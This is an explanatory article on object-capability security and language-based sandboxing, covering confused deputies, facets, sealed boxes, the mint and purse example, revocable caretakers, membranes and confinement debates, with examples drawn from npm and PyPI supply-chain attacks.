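# Object-capability security and language-based sandboxing, from Java's Security Manager to runtime permissions

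## What does it mean to sandbox a program inside its own language?

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which people can run a program without trusting it. In most sandboxes, the operating system or hardware enforces the restrictions from outside the program, limiting which memory, files and network connections it can use. In a language-based sandbox, the language runtime enforces them. The runtime is the software that loads and executes programs written in a given language, such as the Java virtual machine or a web browser's JavaScript engine. It controls what each piece of code can access, while trusted and untrusted code run in the same process.

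Designers have controlled what code can do in several ways. Java's Security Manager allowed or refused an operation based on which code was calling. Deno and Node.js, which run JavaScript outside the browser, decide based on what the user has allowed the whole process to do. An object-capability language has no separate check of this kind, because code can use only the objects that other code has given it.

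### Code that nobody has read

In the 1990s the usual example of untrusted code was the applet, a small program that a web page sent to the visitor's browser. A plug-in, which adds a feature to an editor or a browser, poses the same problem for longer because it stays loaded. Packages are the most numerous case. A developer who installs one library from npm, the public registry for JavaScript, usually also installs everything that library depends on, and rarely reads any of it. Language models now produce untrusted code too, and users may run it seconds later.

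The trust is sometimes misplaced on a large scale. In August 2026, self-spreading malware called ChainDrop got into more than 400 npm packages with over two billion monthly installs, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gives a count three times as high. Popular libraries were among the packages hit, so caution about obscure ones would not have been enough.

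Take a spell-checker plug-in for a text editor. Its job is to look up the words of one document in one dictionary.

| | What the task needs | What an ordinary process gives it |
|---|---|---|
| The open document | Read | Read, change, delete |
| The dictionary | Read | Read, and often change or delete |
| The user's other files | Nothing | Whatever the user can do to them |
| The network | Nothing | Connections to any reachable machine |
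| Other programs | Nothing | Starting any program the user can start |

Attackers have used this disguise. *Malicious PyPI Packages spellcheckpy and spellcheckerpy Deliver Python RAT* (Eriksen, 2026) describes two packages on PyPI, the Python registry, that posed as the work of a genuine spell-checker's author. The attacker had hidden code in the Basque dictionary file to download a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine. The first three versions contained the hidden code but nothing to trigger it, and a later one ran it as soon as a program loaded the spell-checker. SC Media (2026) reports over 1,000 downloads before the packages disappeared from the registry.

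A spell-checker needs to open dictionary files, so a rule about those files would not have stopped this attack, which depended on network access. If the package had been able to reach two files and nothing else, the hidden code could still have run and given wrong spellings, but it could not have fetched the trojan.

### The access matrix and the user account

Why does the right-hand column of that table look as it does? The answer lies in how operating systems record rights. In 1971 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the access matrix, a table with the active parties ("subjects") down the side and the resources along the top. For three programs and three files it might look like this:

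| | letter.txt | words.dic | bank.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | read, write | none | none |
| Spell-checker | read | read | none |
| Backup program | read | read | read |

The letter.txt column is an access control list, which lets the editor read and write the file and the other two programs read it. The system stores this list with the file and checks it when a program tries to open the file. The spell-checker's row is a list of capabilities, one for reading letter.txt and one for reading words.dic. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. In an object-capability language, ordinary references to objects serve as capabilities.

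Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two kinds of list are not equivalent, even though both come from the same table. The table is a snapshot that leaves out the rules by which its entries change, and the lists also differ in what they have to name. An access list has to name subjects, so whoever maintains it must know which subjects exist. Because running programs start and stop all day, access lists in practice name user accounts, which are more stable.

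On an ordinary desktop, then, the three rows become a single row for the user, which allows nearly everything. Phones and some newer desktop systems give each application its own rights, but this helps less with a plug-in, because it runs inside its host application and gets whatever rights the host has.

*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and save a score, yet it can also read the user's mail and delete the user's files without breaking any rule of the operating system. The advice given after a real compromise reflects the same broad access. After attackers put credential-stealing malware into a plug-in that supplies memory to AI agents, the recommendation in SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* was to replace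 every secret reachable from the affected user's home environment.

### Permission and authority

The cells of an access matrix hold permissions. A permission is a right that a system's rules record directly, such as an entry in a Java policy file or a flag on the Deno command line. Authority is broader and covers everything a piece of code can cause to happen, directly or through other code that acts for it.

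Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* gives an example of the difference between permission and authority. Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, though his cell in the access matrix is still empty. The spell-checker could be in Bob's position if it has no permission to use the network but can call the editor's bug-report function, which posts text to a server. It could then send the user's letter to that server, and nobody could tell this from the permissions alone.

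Ambient authority is authority that code can use just by running in a given process or account, without being handed anything. On Unix, a program opens a file by calling open() with the file's name. It presents no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on the account the process runs under. Most of the spell-checker's excess authority is ambient.

The standard remedy is to give code only the authority its task needs, which is called the principle of least authority. It derives from the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage an accident can do and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Miller and Shapiro point out that it is unclear whether "privileges"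 meant permissions or authority. The distinction matters because a spell-checker with the fewest possible permissions can still have too much authority, as the bug-report function shows.

The least authority a program needs depends on how another program tells it which file to use. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The first, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, passes two names to the copying program, which must open the files itself and so needs the right to open any file the user might name. In the second, `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes the open files to the copying program. The program then needs access only to those two files, although Unix still gives it the user's full authority. Similarly, a plug-in needs access to the file system if an editor passes it a file name, but not if the editor passes it the text.

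A list of permissions written before the program starts has the same problem, because the user will open a different document tomorrow. A list from last week either omits that document, so the spell-checker fails, or covers the whole documents folder, including bank details. Asking the user each time avoids the guesswork but produces what Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro call "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes".

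### Hardy's compiler

Giving a program too much authority is dangerous even when the program is not malicious. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes the best-known case, which occurred about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. Ordinary users were not supposed to write there, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", a special right to write files in its own directory. SYSX also contained the billing records, in a file called BILL.

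Then a user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open that file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had its license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler used its own authority to destroy the file that the user had chosen. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and could not keep them separate. More generally, a confused deputy is a program induced to use its own authority for a caller who lacks it.

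The operating system checked the compiler's identity and allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. Checking the user's identity instead would have protected BILL, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, since STAT had to be protected from users too. The compiler makes two kinds of write, each on behalf of a different party, so checking both against the same identity gives the wrong result for one of them.

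Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but sending output to another directory was a useful feature. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the programmers had written this code before that directory name existed, and someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse only the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and each new one would require another change to the compiler.

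Tymshare's fix was a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats", using the user's authority for one write and its own for the next. This worked until some applications needed to choose among more than two sets of authority, and it did not extend neatly to authority over things other than files. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it had grown to contain fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

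His preferred solution was to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and have the user supply another for the debugging output. The compiler would use each capability only for its intended purpose, and a user without a capability for BILL could not direct output to it. Confusion would still be possible, because a program that tries all its capabilities until one works can still use the wrong one, as Miller and colleagues note in *Capability Myths Demolished*. The same kind of mistake appeared years later in Java's class library.

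### What the runtime has to guarantee

Suppose a runtime records that the spell-checker plug-in may read two files, and its file-opening function checks that record. The record is in the same memory as the plug-in, so if the plug-in can calculate a memory address and write to it, as a C program can, it can alter the record. It could also read the user's letter, or anything else the editor has open, directly from memory without opening a file. The runtime must prevent this kind of memory access before it can enforce any rule about files.

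The first requirement is memory safety, which means that code can read and write only the memory of objects it legitimately holds. It cannot access memory past the end of an array or use memory that the runtime has reassigned. The second is type safety, which means that code cannot treat a value of one type as another, and in particular cannot turn a number into a reference. The runtime must also protect private state, so that code can reach an object's internal data only through the operations the object offers. Otherwise, a spell-checker given a harmless object by the editor could extract an open network connection from it.

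Miller and Shapiro say that an object-capability language must, among other things, prevent programs from forging pointers or accessing another object's private state. C++ fails because a program can convert an integer into a pointer. They also exclude Java because its objects can communicate through shared global variables, though this does not rule out a sandbox of Java's own kind. The loader, which starts new code running, must ensure that the code cannot break the language's rules, either by verifying the code or with help from the hardware.

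Process isolation requires none of these properties from the language. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the basic hardware version, in which a special register holds the start and length of the memory a program may use, and the processor checks every memory reference against it. Only a supervisor program, running with a privileged bit set, can change the register. The isolated program can be written in any language, including C. Modern processes work on the same principle with more elaborate hardware. A container is a group of processes that has a restricted view of files and the network and shares one operating-system kernel with other containers. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer and usually runs its own kernel.

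A language-based sandbox allows finer-grained isolation than separate processes do. The editor can pass the plug-in a single object through an ordinary function call, without copying data between processes, and can isolate each of fifty plug-ins without starting fifty processes. The drawback is usually a larger trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the protection to hold. A process relies mainly on the hardware and the kernel. A language-based sandbox usually relies on those plus the runtime, the verifier or compiler, and every library function that holds more authority than its callers. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for small protection mechanisms applies here. A flaw that grants unwanted access does not show up in normal use, so someone has to find it by inspection, and inspection works only on small designs.

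The two approaches combine well, and many systems put a language runtime inside a restricted process. Neither protects against code that runs outside the boundary. Tensorlake, for example, provides isolated environments for AI agents and AI-written code. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) recounts how a malicious release of Tensorlake's development kit ran during installation, directly on developers' workstations and servers, where it tried to collect credentials without compromising the sandboxing technology.

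## How does the object-capability model work?

A runtime that protects memory, types and private state can support several kinds of sandbox. The object-capability model builds on those guarantees using only rules about how code gets and uses references to objects, with no table of permissions.

In the object-capability model, "capability" means only a reference to an object. The name can mislead because, as the blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) points out, programmers also call a system's features its capabilities.

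### The rules

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, his doctoral thesis, describes a running program as a collection of objects. Each object combines code with state, and its state consists of the references it holds. Objects interact by sending messages, which in most languages means calling methods, and a message can carry references as arguments. The model then imposes four rules:

1. Code cannot forge a reference.
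2. Each object's state is private.
3. An object can affect the world outside itself only by calling objects to which it holds references. Files, screens and network connections are objects too.
4. There is no ambient authority. Anything that all code can reach automatically, such as a global variable, must be harmless.

In *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript*, Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh (2013) state the last rule precisely for their restricted form of JavaScript. Code cannot reassign the global variables, and every object reachable from them is unchangeable. This allows a global square-root function but not a global function that opens files. It also rules out a global variable that any code can write to, because two objects could use it to exchange references.

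A method starts with only the references in the call's arguments and its object's state, plus any constants in its code. It can get more references by creating new objects or by receiving them as results from the objects it calls.

Miller does not count plain data as a capability, because any code that can work out a value can have it, whether that value is the number 7, a password or a private key. The model controls which code can call an object, but it cannot stop code from keeping text it has already read.

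### Four ways to get a reference

Suppose an editor, a spell-checker and a game run in the same process. Each arrow below is a reference that one object holds to another.

```
Editor ───> Checker ───> Dictionary
Editor ───> Dictionary
Editor ───> Letter
Editor ───> BugReporter ───> Network

Game ─────> ScoreFile
```

The checker cannot reach the letter yet. Miller lists four ways in which an object can come to hold a reference:

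| Way | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | The reference exists when the analysis begins | The game already holds its score file |
| Parenthood | An object creates another and holds the only reference to it | The checker creates a list for misspelt words |
| Endowment | An object creates another and gives it, at birth, a reference that the creator holds | The editor created the checker with the dictionary inside |
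| Introduction | An object passes one object it can reach to another object it can reach | The editor calls `checker.check(letter)` |

Introduction requires the editor to hold references to both the letter and the checker. According to Miller, Lampson's account of capabilities omitted the requirement to hold a reference to the recipient, and the early system Cal-TSS did not impose it. Without that requirement, a program could send authority to a part of the graph it had no connection to.

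The checker cannot get access to the network on its own. It cannot make a reference to the existing network object, and the only object it can call is the dictionary, which returns text. The editor could give it the bug reporter, which would let it use the network in some ways, but the editor cannot pass on the network object itself unless the bug reporter first hands it over. No object can introduce the game to any of the others, because none holds references into both groups.

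The same reasoning works for a graph of any size. A new object is connected to its creator. An introduction adds an arrow between two objects that were already connected through the introducer. Assigning a value to a variable can only copy, move or drop a reference that the object already has. None of these steps can join two separate groups of objects, so separate groups stay separate. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Garbage collection relies on similar reasoning to reclaim memory that the program can no longer reach.

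The argument covers only calls that the model describes. Miller leaves out covert channels, such as one program signalling to another by varying its response time.

### The spell-checker, written twice

In a language with a global function for opening files, the spell-checker might look like this:

```
function check(documentName, dictionaryName) {
  text  = open(documentName).readAll()
  words = open(dictionaryName).readAll()
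  return wordsNotIn(text, words)
}
```

In an object-capability language there is no global `open`. The editor passes in two file objects that allow reading only:

```
function check(document, dictionary) {
  text  = document.readAll()
  words = dictionary.readAll()
  return wordsNotIn(text, words)
}
```

The two versions are equally long and do the same job. They differ in what an attacker could do after replacing the body of the function:

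| A malicious version could | Global `open` | Two read-only file objects |
|---|---|---|
| Read the letter and the dictionary | Yes | Yes |
| Change the letter | Yes | No |
| Read or overwrite the user's other files | Yes | No |
| Connect to a server | Yes, if the language also has a global network function | No |
| Report wrong spellings | Yes | Yes |
| Run forever or use up memory | Yes | Yes |
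| Hide text from the letter in its list of misspelt words | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row matters if the editor sends that list somewhere, such as to a server that collects common errors. The checker could then get text out through the editor.

A malicious checker could also keep the `document` reference and read the file again next week, after the user has added to it. An ordinary reference does not expire, and revoking access requires an extra object between the checker and the file.

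### Wrappers, facets and sealed boxes

Where do the read-only file objects come from? The editor needs to write to the letter, so its own reference allows both reading and writing. It makes a weaker one with a wrapper:

```
function readOnly(file) {
  return {
    readAll: () => file.readAll()
  }
}

checker.check(readOnly(letter), readOnly(dictionary))
```

Passing on a weaker version of a capability like this is called attenuation. The wrapper has a single method and keeps `file` in its private state, so the checker cannot access the file directly. The editor's programmer needed neither an administrator's approval nor a change to the operating system. Other wrappers could reveal only the first page or refuse requests after the hundredth.

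Miller points out that a simple wrapper is safe only if the wrapped object does not pass its callers a direct reference to itself. For example, if `readAll` returned a document object with a link back to the original file instead of plain text, the checker could follow the link and write to the file.

A programmer who is designing an object from scratch can divide its powers from the beginning. Take the user's personal word list, to which the editor adds words and in which the checker looks them up:

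```
function makeWordList() {
  words  = emptySet()
  lookup = { has: word => words.contains(word) }
  adder  = { add: word => words.insert(word) }
  return [lookup, adder]
}
```

Both objects use the same hidden set. Miller calls such objects facets. The editor keeps `adder` and gives the checker `lookup`, which has no method for adding a word. Miller's example is a counter with one facet that counts up and another that counts down. Trying to count down with the upward facet causes an error, because that facet has no such method.

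Agoric's software for handling digital assets lets an account's owner publish a "deposit facet" for receiving payments, according to the company's *Purses and Payments*. Anyone can use the facet to pay into the account, but nobody can use it to withdraw money or see the balance.

Sometimes one object has to carry something that it should not be able to use. For this, programmers create a matched pair of objects, a sealer and an unsealer:

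```
[sealer, unsealer] = makeBrandPair()

box  = sealer.seal(letter)
same = unsealer.unseal(box)      // returns the letter
```

The box has no methods, so an object that holds only the box can do nothing except pass it on. Only the unsealer from the same pair can open it. *Abstract Data Types in Object-Capability Systems* (Noble, Drossopoulou and colleagues, 2016) compares the sealer to a public encryption key and the unsealer to the private one. No encryption takes place within a single runtime, because the language already prevents code from looking inside the box.

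Sealing can also show where something came from. If the editor never shares its sealer, any box its unsealer opens must contain something the editor sealed.

### A mint and its purses

Sealed boxes are enough to build a simple currency. In the standard example, which goes back to *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000) by Miller, Morningstar and Frantz, a mint creates money and purses hold it. The people using the purses do not trust one another, and any of them may write their own code.

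The difficulty is that a deposit must change two balances. The receiving purse has to reduce the balance of the paying purse, but under the model's rules one object cannot touch another's private state. Making the balance public would let anybody change it. Noble and colleagues present a version of the classic solution, which looks like this in simplified form:

```
 1  function makeMint() {
 2    [sealer, unsealer] = makeBrandPair()
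 3
 4    function makePurse(balance) {
 5      function decrease(amount) {
 6        if (amount < 0 or amount > balance) return false
 7        balance = balance - amount
 8        return true
 9      }
10      return {
11        getBalance:  () => balance,
12        getDecrease: () => sealer.seal(decrease),
13        sprout:      () => makePurse(0),
14        deposit: (amount, source) => {
15          if (amount < 0) return false
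16          take = unsealer.unseal(source.getDecrease())
17          if (not take(amount)) return false
18          balance = balance + amount
19          return true
20        }
21      }
22    }
23    return { makePurse: makePurse }
24  }
```

Each purse has a private function, `decrease`, that removes money from it. Anyone who holds the purse can ask for this function but gets it in a sealed box. Only purses from the same mint have the unsealer, and they use it only inside `deposit`.

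Suppose the mint's owner creates a purse of 100 for Alice and one of 20 for Bob, and Alice wants to pay Bob 30. She creates an empty purse with `sprout`, moves 30 into it and sends it to Bob, because he could take all 100 if she gave him her own purse.

| Step | Alice | Payment | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mint's owner creates two purses | 100 | – | 20 | 120 |
| `payment = alice.sprout()` | 100 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
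| `payment.deposit(30, alice)` | 70 | 30 | 20 | 120 |
| `bob.deposit(30, payment)` | 70 | 0 | 50 | 120 |

Alice may have kept a reference to the payment purse and could empty it before Bob makes his deposit. Bob should therefore not treat the money as his until `deposit` returns true.

Suppose that Mallory writes her own object with the same methods as a purse. Its `getDecrease` returns a box containing a function that always returns true and removes nothing. She offers the object to Bob as a payment of 1,000. The deposit fails at line 16, before Bob's balance changes, because the mint's unsealer cannot open a box that another sealer made. A genuine purse from a different mint fails at the same line.

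Mallory could try putting the box from a real purse she holds inside her fake purse. Line 16 would then succeed, but line 17 would withdraw the money from her real purse, so she would have paid in the ordinary way.

Line 6 prevents a different kind of fraud by testing the amount against the balance. Without that test, Mallory could pay 1,000 from an empty purse and then abandon it with a balance of minus 1,000. The mint must also stay private, because anyone who holds it can create a purse containing any amount.

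A JavaScript version needs one more check because the language has a special number value, NaN ("not a number"), that is neither less than zero nor greater than any balance. A deposit of NaN would pass every test above and leave both purses with a balance of NaN, from which their holders could withdraw any sum. The JavaScript library that Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh describe includes a function, `Nat`, that accepts only whole numbers from zero up to the largest that JavaScript represents exactly. The capability structure would not prevent this attack, since the attacker uses only references she is supposed to have.

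The code contains no list of users and does not check the caller's identity. The Spritely Institute's *Simple Mint* documents a version with the same four purse methods for Goblins, a programming library.

### Permission and authority in the graph

In a reference graph the arrows are permissions, and authority also depends on how the objects along a path behave. The read-only letter shows the difference:

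```
Checker ───> Wrapper ───> Letter
```

The checker has no permission on the letter. It has authority to read the letter because the wrapper forwards read requests. It lacks authority to change the letter only because the wrapper's programmer left out a write method.

This affects how a reviewer should answer a question such as "Could the checker ever change the letter?" Miller compares several methods. Looking only at the arrows gives the answer "no", which happens to be right, but it would also wrongly give "no" if the question were whether the checker could read the letter. Following every path and assuming that each object does whatever it can gives the answer "perhaps", because a badly written wrapper might forward writes. This method is safe but would rule out many harmless designs. Miller prefers to follow the paths and also take account of code that the reviewer has read and trusts,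 here the wrapper's.

He expresses the relationship between these answers as

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

EA, the eventual authority, is everything that each object will be able to cause. Nobody can calculate it in general, because it depends on what arbitrary programs will do. TA is the larger set found from the arrows alone, assuming the worst about every object. BA lies between them and uses knowledge of the trusted code. If "the checker changes the letter" is not in BA, it cannot be in EA either, so the reviewer can approve the design without reading the checker.

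The approval is only as reliable as the review of the wrapper, but a five-line wrapper is much easier to check than a 5,000-line plug-in.

Permission lists can also mislead the people responsible for security about who has access. Miller discusses a proposal by Karger and Herbert to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use a given resource. Because the editor's programmer followed good practice, the list for the letter would include the wrapper but omit the checker, which reads the letter through the wrapper.

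### When choosing a file grants access to it

The editor now gives its spell-checker very little access, but the editor itself still needs files, and nobody can list in advance which ones. A powerbox solves this by treating the user's choice of a file as permission for the editor to use it.

```
function makePowerbox(allFiles, screen) {
  return {
    chooseFile: () => {
      name = screen.showOpenDialog(allFiles.names())
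      return allFiles.open(name)
    }
  }
}
```

The desktop creates the powerbox and gives it to the editor, which has no other way to access the user's files. When the user clicks "Open", the editor calls `chooseFile()`. The powerbox displays the usual dialog box, the user picks letter.txt, and the editor receives an object for that one file. It never receives the names of the other files. It can then wrap the object and pass it to the spell-checker.

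The user sees no separate prompt asking whether the editor may access the file, because picking it in the dialog already shows that the user wants to open it.

Miller describes two systems that worked this way. CapDesk was an experimental desktop for programs written in the object-capability language E. Users gave a program access to a file by double-clicking the file or dragging it onto the program. Polaris applied the idea to existing Windows programs such as Excel, which expect to open files by name. It ran each program in a separate user account with almost no rights, then gave that account access to a file when the user chose it. Miller reports that Polaris users routinely left spreadsheet macros on because they no longer feared their documents, though he gives no figures.

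The powerbox has to be trustworthy, because it can open every file the user can. Miller says that a flaw in CapDesk would expose everything the user had. The method also depends on having a user action to interpret. An email program needs to contact its mail server when nobody is clicking anything, so in Miller's design the user grants that access in advance, as a setting. If an attacker tricks the user into choosing the wrong file, that choice still grants access to it.

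### From Dennis and Van Horn to E

Henry Levy's *Early Capability Architectures* credits the word "capability" to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT, who introduced it in 1966. They were designing a hypothetical supervisor, the core of an operating system, for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry pointed to a resource, such as a block of memory, and recorded what the computation could do with it, such as read it but not write to it. Programs referred to an entry by its position in the list and could not edit the list directly.

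Several features of the later model were already present. A programmer testing faulty code could start it with a separate C-list and grant it only selected capabilities, in weakened form if necessary. A program could also call a protected routine that ran with its own C-list and pass it a capability as an argument, much as the editor does when it calls the spell-checker.

Programming-language researchers reached similar rules in a different way. Carl Hewitt's 1973 Actors model described computation as objects that exchange messages. Miller says his rules for acquiring references essentially restate the "locality laws" that Hewitt and Henry Baker published later in the decade. He thinks operating-system researchers largely missed this work because the rules were presented together with the rest of the Actors model.

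Norm Hardy, who told the story of the confused compiler, was an architect of KeyKOS, a capability operating system that began at Tymshare and later passed to Key Logic. Miller credits Key Logic's programmers with much of the modern understanding of how to write an object that serves its well-behaved callers correctly even while other callers attack it. He says they published descriptions of their systems but did not write down these design rules.

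The E language combined the two traditions. Miller and others began it at Electric Communities, which released the code as open source when its business plans changed. E's references also work across a network, where no single runtime can prevent forgery. E instead gives each remote object a random number too long to guess feasibly, and a machine reveals that number only after the machine at the other end has cryptographically proved its identity.

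In his thesis, Miller uses E to argue that good security and good program structure call for largely the same habits. Programmers already hide information from parts of a program that don't need it, and least authority likewise limits what those parts can do to what they need. He also argues that the benefit multiplies when authority is restricted at several levels: between users, between one user's applications, between an application's modules, and between individual objects. He illustrates this with an access matrix in which a row's height is the probability *p* that an attacker can corrupt a program, and a column's width is the damage *d* from abuse of a resource. Total exposure is the filled area, which is the sum of *p* × *d* over every cell where the program has authority. If restrictions at each of four levels removed half of the remaining area, one sixteenth of the original would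 be left.

That fraction is only an illustration, and Miller acknowledges he does not know how to measure the real quantities. The practical evidence in the thesis is also limited. It includes the DarpaBrowser, a web browser built in E to run untrusted page-drawing code, which Miller presents as a proof of concept rather than a practical product. David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed its security and reported many vulnerabilities.

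Miller devotes much of the thesis to answering earlier theoretical analyses, which had concluded that capability systems could neither withdraw access once granted nor stop it from spreading. He argues that these analyses went wrong by counting permissions and ignoring what programs do with them.

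## Can a capability be taken back or kept from spreading?

Critics of capability systems have long made three claims, which Miller and colleagues collected in 2003 and called myths. The first is that capability lists are only access control lists grouped by holder instead of by resource. The second is that nobody can withdraw a capability. Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that with unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". The third is that capabilities spread without control. Paul Karger wrote in his 1988 doctoral thesis that capability systems have "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem", the problem of stopping a program from leaking the data it works on.

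Access control lists and capability lists are not equivalent, because they differ in how rights change, which the access matrix leaves out. One difference favours access control lists, since the owner of a list can later delete an entry. A program that holds a capability keeps it, and even the resource's creator cannot remove it.

### A reference with an off switch

Redell described a solution in his 1974 doctoral thesis. The editor gives the checker a caretaker, an object that forwards every call to a target until someone switches it off:

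```
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  caretaker = {
    onAnyCall: (method, args) => {
      if (target == null) throw "access revoked"
      return target[method](args)
    }
  }
  revoker = {
    revoke: () => { target = null }
  }
  return [caretaker, revoker]
}
```

Here `onAnyCall` stands for a handler that receives calls to any method, so the same code works for a file, a purse or a network connection. Miller and Shapiro give the pattern in E and point to similar features in Smalltalk and Java. The two objects share the variable `target`, which no other code can reach.

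| Step | `target` afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The editor runs `[view, revoker] = makeCaretaker(readOnly(letter))` | Read-only letter | The editor holds both objects |
| 2. The editor calls `checker.check(view, readOnly(dictionary))` | Read-only letter | The checker holds `view` |
| 3. The checker calls `view.readAll()` | Read-only letter | The checker gets the text |
| 4. The checker passes `view` to a grammar helper | Read-only letter | The helper can read the letter too |
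| 5. The editor calls `revoker.revoke()` | Null | The path to the letter is gone |
| 6. The checker or the helper calls `view.readAll()` | Null | Error |

A malicious checker that saves its reference in order to read the letter next week now gets an error. It still holds `view`, so in a strict sense the critics were right that nobody can revoke a capability, but the editor has revoked the access it gave. Miller and Shapiro say Chander, Dean and Mitchell missed this because they analysed only permissions. The checker never had permission on the letter itself, and its permission to call the caretaker is the same before and after step 5.

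The editor cannot insert a caretaker after it has handed over the letter directly. Revocation also cuts off everyone who received access through the same caretaker. To cut off the helper alone, the checker would have had to give it a second caretaker wrapped around the first. Each layer adds a call, but Karger suggested that a cache could remove most of the delay, and the capability operating systems KeyKOS and EROS both used this technique.

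### Membranes

Like the read-only wrapper, the caretaker fails if its target hands out direct references, as Miller and Shapiro acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose the letter's method `paragraph(3)` returns an object for the third paragraph. The checker calls it through the caretaker and receives the real paragraph object. After the editor revokes access to the letter, the checker can still read that paragraph and follow any link from it back to the whole document.

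A membrane closes this gap by wrapping every object that passes through it:

```
function makeMembrane(root) {
  revoked = false
  function wrap(x) {
    if (isPlainData(x)) return x
    return {
      onAnyCall: (method, args) => {
        if (revoked) throw "access revoked"
        return wrap(x[method](args.map(wrap)))
      }
    }
  }
  return [wrap(root), { revoke: () => { revoked = true } }]
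}
```

When the checker requests the third paragraph, it now gets a wrapper, and if it follows the link from there to the document, it gets another. All the wrappers read the same variable, `revoked`, so one call disables them all.

The membrane also wraps arguments, because references can leave through them. Suppose the checker calls `view.eachParagraph(listener)` with its own listener object, and the letter calls `listener.visit(paragraph)` for each paragraph. The membrane wrapped the listener when the checker passed it in, so the letter's call goes through the membrane, which wraps the paragraph before the listener receives it.

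A complete membrane needs more than these lines. It must also wrap errors, because an error that the letter throws could carry a reference. It should remove the wrapper when an object returns to the side it came from, or the letter's code won't recognise its own paragraphs. *Object views* (Meyerovich and Miller, 2010) describes a JavaScript library that wraps shared objects in a similar way and intercepts every attempt to use them, so developers can give different recipients different views of the same object.

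### What a new object starts with

People fear that capabilities spread without control partly because capabilities are often compared to keys, which anyone can copy and give to anyone else. Miller and colleagues say that nobody could confine capabilities if they worked like that. In the object-capability model, however, a program can pass a reference only to a recipient it can already reach.

Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten objected in a 1997 paper on Java security that two programs able to exchange references "can share their capabilities without system mediation". That is true, but whoever sets up the programs can control whether they exchange references at all.

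The decision to confine a program has to be made when it starts. Miller and Shapiro compare a confined program to a pocket calculator from the days before wireless. A customer who distrusted the manufacturer could still enter private figures, because no wires came out of the box. In an object system, references take the place of wires, but the customer cannot see them. If a vendor supplies a text editor with a spell-checker that is already running, the spell-checker may hold a reference to the network in its private state, which the editor cannot detect.

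The editor can avoid this problem by accepting only code and starting the checker itself:

```
checker = loader.load(checkerCode, { dictionary: readOnly(dictionary) })
```

The loader creates an object from code and a set of starting references. Code is plain data, so the vendor cannot hide a reference in it. The new checker holds only the dictionary, so the editor decides which other existing objects the checker can ever reach. The editor can start a separate checker for each document, and the checkers cannot communicate unless the editor connects them.

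If a vendor wants to keep the code secret, a trusted factory object holds it and starts new checkers on request. The editor verifies that the factory is genuine with a check much like opening a sealed box. KeyKOS had such factories, and Karger acknowledged in the same 1988 thesis that KeyKOS achieved confinement with them, despite his general verdict on capability systems.

None of this helps with a program that is already running. The editor can give the program revocable access to new things, but it cannot take away references the program obtained elsewhere.

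### Boebert's argument

Isolation is too strict for some purposes. Military systems, for instance, let information flow from lower to higher levels of secrecy but not back. The Simple Security Property lets a program read only what is at or below its own level, and the \*-property (pronounced "star property") lets it write only at or above that level.

In 1984 Boebert argued that an unmodified capability machine could not enforce the \*-property. By "unmodified" he meant that capabilities were the machine's only means of controlling access to storage. His example has two programs and two areas of memory, and the system hands out capabilities according to the two rules:

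| | Low memory | High memory |
|---|---|---|
| Low program | read, write | write |
| High program | read | read, write |

The attack takes three steps:

1. The low program stores its capability for writing to low memory in low memory itself.
2. The high program reads low memory, as the rules allow, and obtains that capability.
3. The high program reads a secret from high memory and uses the capability to write it to low memory, where the low program can read it.

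Later authors took this as a general result. Gong cited it in 1989 as showing that a classic capability system could not solve the confinement problem.

Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works on the machine Boebert described, but deny that it works on capability systems in general. Step 2 succeeds only if reading data and reading capabilities are the same operation, and nearly all capability systems keep them separate. Such systems can let the high program read data, but not capabilities, from low memory, so the attack fails.

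Miller and Shapiro give an answer in ordinary code, which they call a data diode. It replaces the shared memory with two objects:

```
function makeDiode() {
  value = 0
  writer = { write: n => { if (isInteger(n)) value = n } }
  reader = { read: () => value }
  return [writer, reader]
}
```

The system starts both programs itself, gives `writer` to the low program and `reader` to the high one, and provides no other connection between them. If the low program tries to send a capability, the integer test rejects it. The high program has no method for sending anything back.

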